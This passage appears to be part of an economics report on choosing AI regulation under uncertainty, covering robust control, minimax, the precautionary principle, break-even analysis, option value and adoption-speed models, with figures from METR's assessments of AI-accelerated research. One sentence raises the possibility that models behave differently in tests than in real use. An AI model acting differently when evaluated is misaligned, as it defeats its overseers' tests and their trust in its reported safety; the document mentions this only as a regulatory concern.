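A regulator that has a best guess but doesn't fully trust it can use another method, which Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, set out. The imaginary opponent may shift the probabilities towards bad outcomes, but at a price that rises with the size of the shift. With a standard measure of that size, the regulator should choose the policy with the lowest value of:

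ξ log E[exp(loss/ξ)]

Here E is the average under the best guess, and ξ sets the penalty for shifting probabilities away from that guess. If ξ is very large, the penalty deters any real shift and the regulator minimises expected loss. If ξ is close to zero, the opponent can shift the probabilities freely and the regulator is back to minimax. Suppose the best guess gives the dangerous world a 10 percent probability, so minimising expected loss favours light rules. With ξ at 50, the values are about 25 for light rules, 14 for staged rules and 29 for the halt. Moderate distrust of the estimate thus justifies staged rules but not a halt. Hansen and Sargent warn against treating uncertainty as a reason for passivity. They also warn against looking only at bad outcomes, which can lead to extreme policies that perform poorly in normal conditions.

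In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims rejects minimax as a guide to policy because it violates the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an action whether or not an event happened should prefer it before finding out. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example, which Chamberlain (2020) also uses, shows how people break the principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, most people switch to preferring black or yellow over red or yellow. Minimax leads to the same switch because it favors the bet with more guaranteed winning balls, which is red in the first choice, with 30, and black or yellow in the second, with 60. But yellow pays the same in either bet, so adding it shouldn't change anyone's choice.

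People who choose this way can accept trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone holds one bet on black and another on red or yellow, which together pay exactly $100 whichever ball is drawn. A dealer offers to replace the bet on black with one on red for $1, and then to replace the bet on red or yellow with one on black or yellow for another $1. A person who judges each exchange separately by its worst case accepts both. The new bets together also pay exactly $100, so the person has lost $2.

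Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people don't wish to follow Savage's principles, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory supports him to the extent that it shows such choices to be free of contradiction. Manski, quoted by Barlevy, regards using minimax as a matter of personal taste. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) object in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that anyone who accepts the choices Ellsberg defends as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information.

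Taste seems a weaker defence for a public agency than for a private gambler, because a regulator has to justify its decisions to people with different tastes. An AI regulator that avoided information would also fail at a central part of its job. Sims still finds minimax useful for showing what a policymaker would have to believe to justify the minimax choice. In the table of losses, the halt minimises expected loss only if the dangerous world is at least as likely as the safe one. A regulator that favours the halt because of its worst case should ask whether it believes the dangerous world is that likely.

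Sims also complains that economists had applied robust control to minor uncertainties while making fixed assumptions about the major ones. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it checked whether its testing requirement works at every plausible examiner error rate, but assumed that models behave the same in tests as in use.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* brings worst-case reasoning into law, but how strongly depends on its wording. It has more than twenty definitions, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares three. Under the weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong version, signed by scientists and activists in 1998, drops the cost-effectiveness condition and puts the burden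 of proof on those who propose an activity. A "super-strong" version forbids a risky activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

The weak version is compatible with minimising expected loss. The super-strong version is like minimax, but in effect it ignores the loss of 30 in the table that a halt causes in a safe world. Some of the technology industry's supporters make the opposite error and in effect ignore the loss of 100. For example, Kaivanto quotes a 2019 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argues that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits.

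The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the strong principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids everything, including inaction. Blocking nuclear power can mean burning more coal, and patients can die while regulators make sure a new drug is safe. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may vividly imagine an AI disaster but not the patients who would have lived if an AI-designed drug had arrived a year earlier.

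Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argued that governments should pay for a margin of safety even when nobody can reliably estimate the probability, as long as they also count the costs and risks of the protection. To see why the size of the harm matters so much, suppose that the loss in the table's dangerous world is 10,000 under light rules and 4,000 under staged rules, but still 20 under a halt. Minimax and minimax regret now both lead to the halt, and so does minimizing expected loss if the dangerous world has a probability above 1 in 200. The choice of criterion matters much less when one option prevents nearly all of a catastrophe and causes only moderate losses itself. It isn't clear, however, that an AI halt would do this, since other countries might not join it.

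*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses precaution to argue for AI regulation. It argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, because experts generally accept that the risk is above zero and the harm would be enormous. Sunstein's objection applies to the claim that the risk is above zero, because the same is true of almost any policy, including a halt. The argument needs at least a rough idea of how large the risk is and how much a rule would reduce it.

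AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes the opposite case, arguing that risk-management frameworks built on the precautionary principle suit older AI systems but not large language models. It recommends regulating specific applications instead. That could work for a medical chatbot, but a model that can attack computer networks may be dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it.

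Kaivanto thinks the two camps could agree on weak versions of their principles, in which the regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If one loss is much larger, the regulator should act at once to avoid it. Otherwise it should wait and monitor, perhaps by letting companies test products on a small scale under supervision. But Kaivanto considers general-purpose models poorly suited to such trials, because the models have so many uses that nobody can credibly identify the losses from a mistake.

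### The dismal theorem

Probabilities may not help if the possible harm has no limit. Suppose a harm of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a harm of 4 has a probability of 1/4, a harm of 8 has a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probabilities were 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on instead, the total would be only 2. The result depends on whether the probabilities shrink faster than the harms grow, which is hard to learn from data because the worst events are so rare.

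The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar problem in climate policy, which he called the *dismal theorem*, in a 2009 paper. He argued that limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide leaves extreme warming more probable than a bell curve would suggest. He also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people get poorer. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on where the analyst chooses to cut off the worst outcomes.

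William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities of extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough as the outcomes get worse, people's aversion to ruin must be unlimited, and society must be unable to learn about the danger and respond in time. He also objected that the same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending against any tiny chance of ruin, such as that of a large asteroid strike.

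Nordhaus's objection is convincing against infinite spending, but Weitzman's warning about cut-offs still applies to AI. An analysis that includes only fraud, job losses and cyberattacks will support much lighter rules than one that includes extinction, even at a very low probability. Nordhaus's condition about learning in time is also harder to dismiss for AI, because some of the harms might be irreversible.

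### Break-even analysis

A regulator can often make progress by asking how likely a harm must be to justify a rule. This is *break-even analysis*, one of the methods that Gibson and Tang consider for assessing AI rules. In the original table of losses, the break-even probabilities are 1/7 and 1/2. To choose between light and staged rules, the regulator only needs to know whether the chance of a dangerous world is above or below 1/7.

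Suppose a testing requirement would cost $1 billion a year and might prevent an AI-driven attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The requirement breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. If testing would prevent half of such attacks, the chance without testing would have to be at least 0.2 percent a year for the requirement to break even. If the worst plausible harm were instead $500 million a year, the requirement would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all of that harm.

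The method still requires an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, and it offers little protection against exaggerated damage estimates. If an advocate multiplies the damage by a thousand, the break-even probability falls by the same factor, and almost any rule looks worthwhile. In *Rules for Robots*, a framework for AI governance from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel urges regulators to think in terms of tradeoffs and avoid "Pascal's mugging", philosophers' term for letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm dictate a decision.

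Even so, a break-even figure shows which disagreements matter. If experts put the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar attack anywhere between 1 and 10 percent, every estimate is above break-even, and the regulator can adopt the testing duty without deciding who is right. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 10 percent, some are below break-even, so the disagreement affects whether the duty is worth having, and the regulator should find out why the experts disagree.

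## When does uncertainty call for a stronger response?

Economists have found several situations in which uncertainty is a reason to do more. In one of them, the problem itself is hard to predict, and the more of it the regulator leaves in place, the wider the range of possible results. Brainard's argument for a smaller step applies instead when the effects of the rule are hard to predict.

### Unknown persistence

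Suppose that outside events push AI risk away from its target every year, and that a share p of each disturbance carries over into the next year. The regulator sees last year's disturbance, x, but must set its rule before it sees this year's. It chooses a fixed response a, which means that its rule offsets a times x. Barlevy adapted this set-up from an argument by Thomas Sargent. The regulator knows exactly what its rule does, and the gap it leaves is:

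(p − a)x + new disturbance

A regulator that knew p would set a equal to p. If it gets p wrong, the size of the resulting miss also depends on x, which tends to be larger when p is high because old disturbances pile up. If new disturbances have variance v, the variance of x is v/(1 − p²), and the average loss is:

v(p − a)²/(1 − p²) + v

The table shows this loss for p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with v = 100. It leaves out the final v, which is the same in every row.

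| Response (a) | Loss if p is 0.5 | Loss if p is 0.9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.2 | 42.1 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.766 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.819 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 21.3 | 0 | 10.7 |

Mistaking a persistence of 0.9 for 0.5 causes four times as much loss as the opposite mistake. A response at the midpoint, 0.7, is therefore too weak, although the regulator would choose it if it knew that persistence was 0.7. The robust response is about 0.77, and the response with the lowest expected loss is slightly stronger, about 0.82, if the two values are equally likely. Both criteria lead to a forceful step here, whereas both could lead to a small one in Brainard's problem. Barlevy concludes that the kind of uncertainty can matter as much as the criterion, and in this example it matters more.

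In 2002 the economist Ulf Söderström reached a similar result for a central bank whose policy also changes how much inflation carries over. Closing more of the gap now makes the future easier to predict, whereas in Brainard's model a stronger response makes it harder to predict. For example, if an AI regulator leaves a gap of 2, next year's gap will be 1 or 1.8. If it leaves a gap of 4, next year's will be 2 or 3.6, which is twice the spread.

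But Barlevy's regulator never learns p, whereas a real one could estimate it better after a few years and adjust. A real regulator is also unsure what its rule does. If that doubt is unrelated to persistence, the best response in the example becomes 0.82/(1 + (s/k)²), where s/k is again the size of the doubt relative to the rule's average effect. When s is half of k, the response is 0.66, back below 0.7. When s equals k, as may well be true of AI rules, it is only 0.41. Unknown persistence in this range is therefore a fairly weak argument for a stronger response, and a regulator with a poorly understood rule should still take a small step.

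The argument becomes much stronger as p approaches 1. If p could be 0.5 or 0.99, the largest loss from treating it as 0.5 is more than 1,200. When p is 1 or above, the disturbance has no stable size and the formula no longer works.

### An unknown trade-off

Barlevy illustrates uncertainty about the trade-off between two goals with a simplified version of a model by the economist Marc Giannoni, in which a central bank cares about both inflation and output. In the AI version, a shock has raised risk by 10 units, and each unit that the regulator removes costs c units of benefit. If it leaves a risk of z, its loss is:

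z² + c²(10 − z)²

If c is 1, it is best to leave 5 units of risk. Now suppose c could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. The worst case is 2, so the robust regulator leaves 8 units. A regulator that gives 0.5 a two-thirds chance and 2 a one-third chance still expects c to average 1, but it leaves 6 units rather than 5 because the squared loss gives more weight to the case where c is 2.

Giannoni's result, which economists describe as an aggressive policy, is aggressive towards only one of the central bank's goals. The bank protects output more strongly and fights inflation less. An AI regulator in the same position protects the benefits of AI more strongly and accepts more danger.

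The result also holds in reverse. If past rules had left risk on target but cut benefits by 10 units, and nobody knew how much risk each restored unit would add, the regulator should restore less than it would if it knew. Uncertainty about the trade-off is a reason to protect whichever goal is already on target, so it can support either side in a debate about AI rules.

### An instrument that may run out

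Central banks fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they can't cut them far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. They can raise rates as far as they like. When rates are near zero, a central bank can therefore correct too much stimulus more easily than too little. Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and three co-authors argued in 2015 that this was a reason to wait longer before raising rates.

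An AI regulator with limited emergency powers has a similar problem. Suppose there is no gap today, next year's gap is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the regulator's powers can close at most 6 units in a year. A regulator that planned for the average gap of 5 would do nothing yet, because it could close that gap next year. But a gap of 10 would leave 4 units open, and the expected loss from waiting is 8.

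The regulator would do better to impose about 1.3 units of restriction now, if it can keep them should next year be bad and lift them should it be good. Restricting AI too much this year causes a loss of 1.8 but reduces next year's expected loss to 3.6, for a total of 5.3. This lower expected loss is a reason to act before any gap exists, whereas unknown persistence changes how strongly to respond to a gap.

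Several tools for regulating AI could run out in this sense. A limit on who may use a model stops working once the model's weights are public. A requirement to test models becomes less useful if models outgrow the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. But acting early can also use up a tool, for example if an unnecessary rule erodes the political support the regulator needs for a later one.

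### Harms that half-measures don't prevent

In Brainard's model, half as much of a rule does half as much good. That assumption fails for some of the worst harms. An attacker needs only one way into a hospital's network, so fixing half of the known holes may not prevent the attack.

In the earlier example of Brainard's formula, the best response was 4, with an expected loss of 20, while a response of 6 had an expected loss of 40. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of an attack that would add a loss of 200, and only a response of at least 6 would prevent it. This adds 40 to the expected loss of every weaker response. The best response is now 6, with an expected loss of 40, compared with 60 for a response of 4.

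The regulator needs to know roughly where the threshold is. If preventing the attack required a response of 10, that response alone would have an expected loss of 200, and the regulator should go back to 4. A forceful response that falls short of the threshold has most of the drawbacks of one that reaches it, but doesn't prevent the harm.

### How central bankers state the exceptions

In 2018 Powell defended gradual rate rises but named two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. The first is when a central bank is trying to avoid a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates stuck at their lower limit. He thought a promise to do whatever it takes works better in that case than a promise of "cautious steps toward doing whatever it takes". The second is when people start to lose confidence that inflation will return to its target.

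Four years later, with euro-area inflation far above target, Schnabel (2022), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, argued for a forceful response in the speech *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*. Schnabel said that Brainard's principle fails when the lower limit on interest rates constrains policy and when the persistence of inflation is unknown. Schnabel preferred a path of "determination" to one of caution, accepting the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. The speech cited the economist Carl Walsh, who had advised central banks some 20 years earlier to assume that inflation is persistent, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. Schnabel admitted that most policymakers had underestimated it over the previous year and a half.

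In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (2024), International Monetary Fund staff Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen estimated how much more aggressive policy would be under this advice. They started from the Fund's January 2023 forecast, in which the European Central Bank's interest rate peaked at 3.7 percent. They then found the policy that would work best if prices and wages depended more on past inflation, and applied it to the original forecast. The rate rose faster and peaked at 4.3 percent, compared with the 4 percent the bank actually reached.

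In a simpler model, assuming high persistence when it is really moderate raises the loss by about 9 percent, while the opposite mistake raises it by about 60 percent. If those percentages apply to losses of similar size, a central bank should act tough whenever it puts the chance of high persistence above about 13 percent. In another test, a bank that waits and changes course after five quarters has to raise rates much more sharply than one that was tough from the start, and inflation still takes longer to come down.

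These results partly reflect the range assumed for persistence, which runs from the usual assumption of 0.4 up to 0.8, so persistence can be higher than the bank thinks but never lower. Barlevy's example is more persuasive because its range is symmetric and it still favours a stronger response. The increase in strength is also modest in both cases. Raising a peak interest rate by 0.6 percentage points is a stronger version of the same policy, and it gives no support for moving from a light reporting duty on AI to a ban.

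### How fast AI progress compounds

The danger from AI could have a persistence above 1 if AI systems help build better ones. The most detailed evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

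Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also says that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

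Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The benchmarks may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

AI could double the speed of progress once without that speed continuing to double. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must work to produce a single doubling. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If AI doubles overall progress through better methods alone, those methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test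 their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The researchers must therefore be working about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to around ten because Anthropic has already used up the easier ideas and each new one is harder to find.

That last step slows progress, so AI has to give researchers more and more help just to maintain the new pace. If its help grows faster than the ideas get harder, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it grows more slowly, the acceleration fades. METR's estimate covers about one year, which is too short to show which will happen.

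Earlier evidence was even less clear. In a February update, METR (2026) noted that software developers in its early-2025 trial took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR thought AI had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026, but had only very weak evidence of how much. Experts' forecasts have also been too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

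Faster progress in AI also does not necessarily widen the gap, because defences can improve too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The current gap could therefore be small even if it is about to grow quickly. In Barlevy's model, a regulator responds in proportion to the size of the disturbance, so a small disturbance calls for a small rule even when persistence is high. The case for a strong AI rule today depends more on instruments running out and on how much harm a delay would do.

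### Does the cost of delay multiply?

Advocates of early action argue that the harm from delay compounds, while the burden of acting early grows by a steady amount each year. For example, a rule with a burden of 5 units a year adds up to 15 over three years, but a gap of 10 units that grows by half each year reaches almost 34 in the same time.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when the government knows least about it. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the intervention no longer works.

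Faster AI progress matters for regulation because legislatures are slow. If a country takes two years to pass a law, a company progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace would make almost four years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in that time. Across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, the figure would be between about two and six years' worth.

Whether early action is worthwhile depends on how fast the gap would grow without it. Suppose the early rule would hold the gap at 10 for three years. If the gap would otherwise have grown by 50 percent a year, the rule prevents about 41 units of excess risk, summed over the three years. If it would have grown by 10 percent a year, the rule prevents only about 6. The rule's burden is equivalent to 15 units, so it is worthwhile only in the first case. A regulator that doesn't know which case it is in should act early if it puts the chance of fast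 growth above about 25 percent. Squaring the units of risk, which this example doesn't do, would favour early action more because the largest gaps come last.

Early action can therefore have been the right decision even if progress is slower than advocates fear, just as insurance can be worth buying even if there is no fire. But the growth rate in the slow case matters. If the gap would have shrunk without any rule, because companies fix their own faults or defenders catch up, early action has no benefit in that case. The probability of fast growth would then have to be at least about 36 percent to justify acting early.

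The argument also assumes that only the danger compounds. Forgone benefits may compound too, since delaying a medical AI also delays the discoveries that would have built on it. If the benefits lost to the rule each year grow at the same rate as the gap, they total about 24 units over three years in the fast case and 17 in the slow one. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected net gain from acting early falls from about 9 units to 4. Advocates of early action need to explain why the dangers of AI would grow faster than its benefits, or why the dangers are harder to reverse. They can explain this well for a public release of dangerous model weights, but not for most consumer products.

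An early rule can also miss its target. Kolt and colleagues describe how developers gave models new abilities in 2024 and 2025 by letting them use more computing power while answering, not only during training. A 2023 cap on training compute alone would have missed these gains. In the example with even odds and a constant yearly cost, an early rule prevents about 24 units of risk on average if it works. If it might do nothing, it needs a 63 percent chance of working to cover its cost of 15. The pandemic comparison favours early action because governments know that infections spread through contact and that closing borders reduces contact. They have much less reason to believe that a particular AI rule, chosen before anyone knows how the next models will work, has a 63 percent chance of slowing the danger down.

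## How fast should AI be allowed to spread while its dangers are still being learned?

A regulator that doubts whether an early rule will work can wait for better evidence, but companies will keep releasing AI products in the meantime. It can also hold the products back while it waits, but then people go without their benefits. The best pace depends on whether a release is reversible and whether the evidence comes from the passage of time, laboratory tests or actual use.

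### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, Claude Henry studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should give extra weight, called *option value*, to the choice that leaves the decision open.

Suppose an AI product has an 80% chance of being safe. Releasing it everywhere brings society a gain of 20 if it is safe and a permanent loss of 50 if it is not. The release is worth 6 on average, so a regulator that had to decide now or never would approve it.

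If a year's wait would reveal whether the product was safe, the regulator would then release it only if it was, which is worth 16 on average. If the regulator counts next year's results at 90 percent of this year's, waiting is worth 14.4. A year's delay that revealed nothing would be worth 5.4, so the option value of waiting is the difference, 9.

If only use can reveal whether the product is safe, waiting a year is worth 5.4, less than the 6 from releasing it at once. But the regulator could run a pilot in a tenth of the country, which is worth a tenth of 6, or 0.6. If the product proves safe, the rest of the country gets it a year later, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 18, or about 13. The total is about 13.6.

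| Choice now | Value if a year's wait reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 6 | 6 |
| Wait a year | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Pilot in one tenth of the country | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The pilot is nearly as good as waiting when waiting works, and far better when it doesn't. But this assumes that a small trial is certain to expose a harmful product. If a trial in a tenth of the country has only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the pilot is worth about 6.3, hardly more than immediate release. The best trial would then cover slightly more than half the country, and even that would be worth only about 8.

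A regulator can also reduce its need to wait by preparing for the harm. If better defences cut the possible loss from 50 to 25, immediate release is worth 11, and waiting a year to learn the truth is worth only 3.4 more. If defences cut the loss below 8, waiting is no longer worthwhile.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

A regulator may keep a restriction in place even if the product turns out to be safe, contrary to what the argument for waiting assumes. A temporary ban creates an agency to run it and companies that profit from it, and the engineers who would have built the product find other work. The economist Robert Pindyck made the general point about environmental policy in 2000. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early, but a policy can also commit society to costs it can't recover, so there is also a reason to delay.

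Suppose the ban in the example might stay in place even after the product proves safe. Waiting is worth 14.4 if the chance of that is zero and 7.2 if it is one half. If the chance is above about 58 percent, immediate release is better. The same threshold applies to the pilot, because the pilot is valuable only if the product can then be released in the rest of the country. The chance might well be above 58 percent for a legislature that seldom repeals anything, but it is probably far lower for an agency whose restriction expires unless the agency renews it.

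Even the prospect of a rule can have lasting effects, because nobody can later recover the years of work that firms didn't do. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after firms faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

A ban can also keep a regulator from getting the evidence that would justify lifting it. If the chance that the product is safe were 0.7 instead of 0.8, full release would be worth −1 and a pilot about 11. A regulator that considered only a ban or a full release would choose the ban, and if only use could reveal whether the product was safe, the regulator would never find out.

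### When learning justifies less precaution

Expecting to know more later can give a regulator reason to be either stricter or more lenient today. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the direction depends on how benefits and harms change with the amount of activity.

Suppose a harm builds up with total use over two years, perhaps because attackers learn something from every answer a model gives. The harm becomes a disaster if total use exceeds a limit, which is equally likely to be 4 or 10 units. Each year's benefit grows with the logarithm of that year's use, so the first units bring the most benefit. A regulator that will never learn the limit has to keep the total to 4 units, and does best by allowing 2 each year. A regulator that will learn the limit after the first year should allow 2.5 units in that year. In the second year, it can allow 1.5 units if the limit is 4, or 7.5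 if the limit is 10.

In the first example, the prospect of learning more was a reason to wait, because bad news would have come too late to undo a full release. Here it is a reason to allow more use, because bad news comes in time to reduce use. The harm is irreversible in both examples, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether to wait.

In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this reasoning to the precautionary principle, using a model of a pollutant that accumulates. They found that the prospect of better science justifies polluting less today only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence is how much extra people save when their future becomes less certain, and risk aversion is how much they dislike a gamble. In the formula economists most often use for people's preferences, the condition holds only if relative risk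 aversion is below 1. If it is higher, as many estimates suggest, a society that expects to learn should allow somewhat more pollution now, because it can adjust later.

A regulator should consider what it could still do if an AI system turned out to be harmful after release. It can tell a company to withdraw a faulty tutoring program, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The prospect of learning more about a model's dangers is therefore a reason to delay releasing its weights.

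### Forty years to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known model of how fast a technology like AI should spread. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it is, the greater the damage. Some sectors that switch can't switch back.

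Society learns about the danger only from the passage of time. In the main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous a little, so that it reaches about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

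In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. One reason is that its capabilities, and therefore the possible damage, grow faster. The other is that less is lost by waiting. The model uses a discount rate of 4 percent a year, so if output grows by 3.8 percent a year, output in the distant future is worth nearly as much today as output next year. A few years' delay then loses only a small part of the total, though people who would have benefited in those years still go without. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

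The 40-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast or a target. With an average of two years instead, the same formula gives full adoption in about 12 years with slower growth and 13 with faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman say these numbers are hugely uncertain.

Their finding that a company bearing only part of the damage will adopt too early is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. Banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower would change that order, whereas a uniform tax would only slow adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some ban of this kind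 always improves on leaving companies alone.

### Learning from use

Gans argues that society can't learn about AI's dangers just by waiting, because many harms appear only when people use a product. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how a generation of students will study once they all have one. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering in the first year that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so society learns nothing if no one adopts it.

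The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first year under this model, if AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, a harmful AI also does damage of 4 a year, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the last column, laboratory tests have an even chance of detecting a harmful AI within a year, however few people use it.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
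|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use is a reason to allow faster adoption. At a 35 percent chance of harm, the first year has an expected loss, but one worth accepting because the regulator finds out whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, a fairly optimistic regulator should keep part of the economy from adopting AI, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe, while a slightly pessimistic one should allow some adoption it would otherwise forbid. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the regulator should allow full adoption, 69 percent adoption or no adoption, depending only on how it learns and whether adoption can be reversed.

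People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how fast it should spread, because they differ on how its dangers will be found. Supporters of slowing frontier development tend to assume that researchers can find the dangers in the extra time, while supporters of rapid release tend to assume that only users can. Both may be right, but about different harms. Tests before release can show whether a model can write a working cyberattack, but they reveal little about its effect on friendships or elections.

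Gans's model also has a limitation that favours rapid adoption. It assumes that a harmful AI never does more than a year's damage before the regulator can react, and that in the reversible case the damage then stops. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. If a regulator needed a year to notice a harm and another to act on it, its situation would be closer to the irreversible case, even if it could in principle switch the product off.

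Delay is useful only if the regulator has something better to switch to. Gans therefore recommends public funding for kinds of AI that companies are neglecting, so that a safer design exists if the dominant one proves harmful.

### Testing, taxes and liability

If companies spread AI too fast because others bear the harm, the textbook remedy is to make the companies pay for it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) explains why this may not work for AI. In the paper's model, a developer can release a product to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the product is, and a harmful product can still be withdrawn.

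Making the developer liable for all harm would lead to the right decision if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But suppose they disagree about a product that would earn 10 and might do harm of 100. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, so it expects a harm of 20 and doesn't want the product released. A developer that honestly believes the chance is 5 percent expects to pay only 5, so it releases the product.

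Liability can fail even when they agree. If the developer can pay only 30 before it goes bankrupt, a 20 percent chance of harm makes its expected payment 6, which is still less than 10.

A tax that developers pay in advance avoids some of these problems, because it uses the regulator's estimate of the harm. The tax can stop a release, but it can't reliably get developers to test on the right number of people. At any given tax, an optimistic developer will test on more people than a pessimistic one, and the regulator doesn't know which kind each developer is. If the regulator asks, developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

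Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the test directly, then use the results to decide whether to approve a wider release. When the risk is low enough, the regulator should skip the test and allow full release. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe.

The conclusion depends on the model. An earlier version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that approval or mandatory testing alone was not enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In the later model, the regulator also judges the results without lobbying or political pressure to approve. A real regulator may have reason to keep liability as a backup in case its approval is a mistake.

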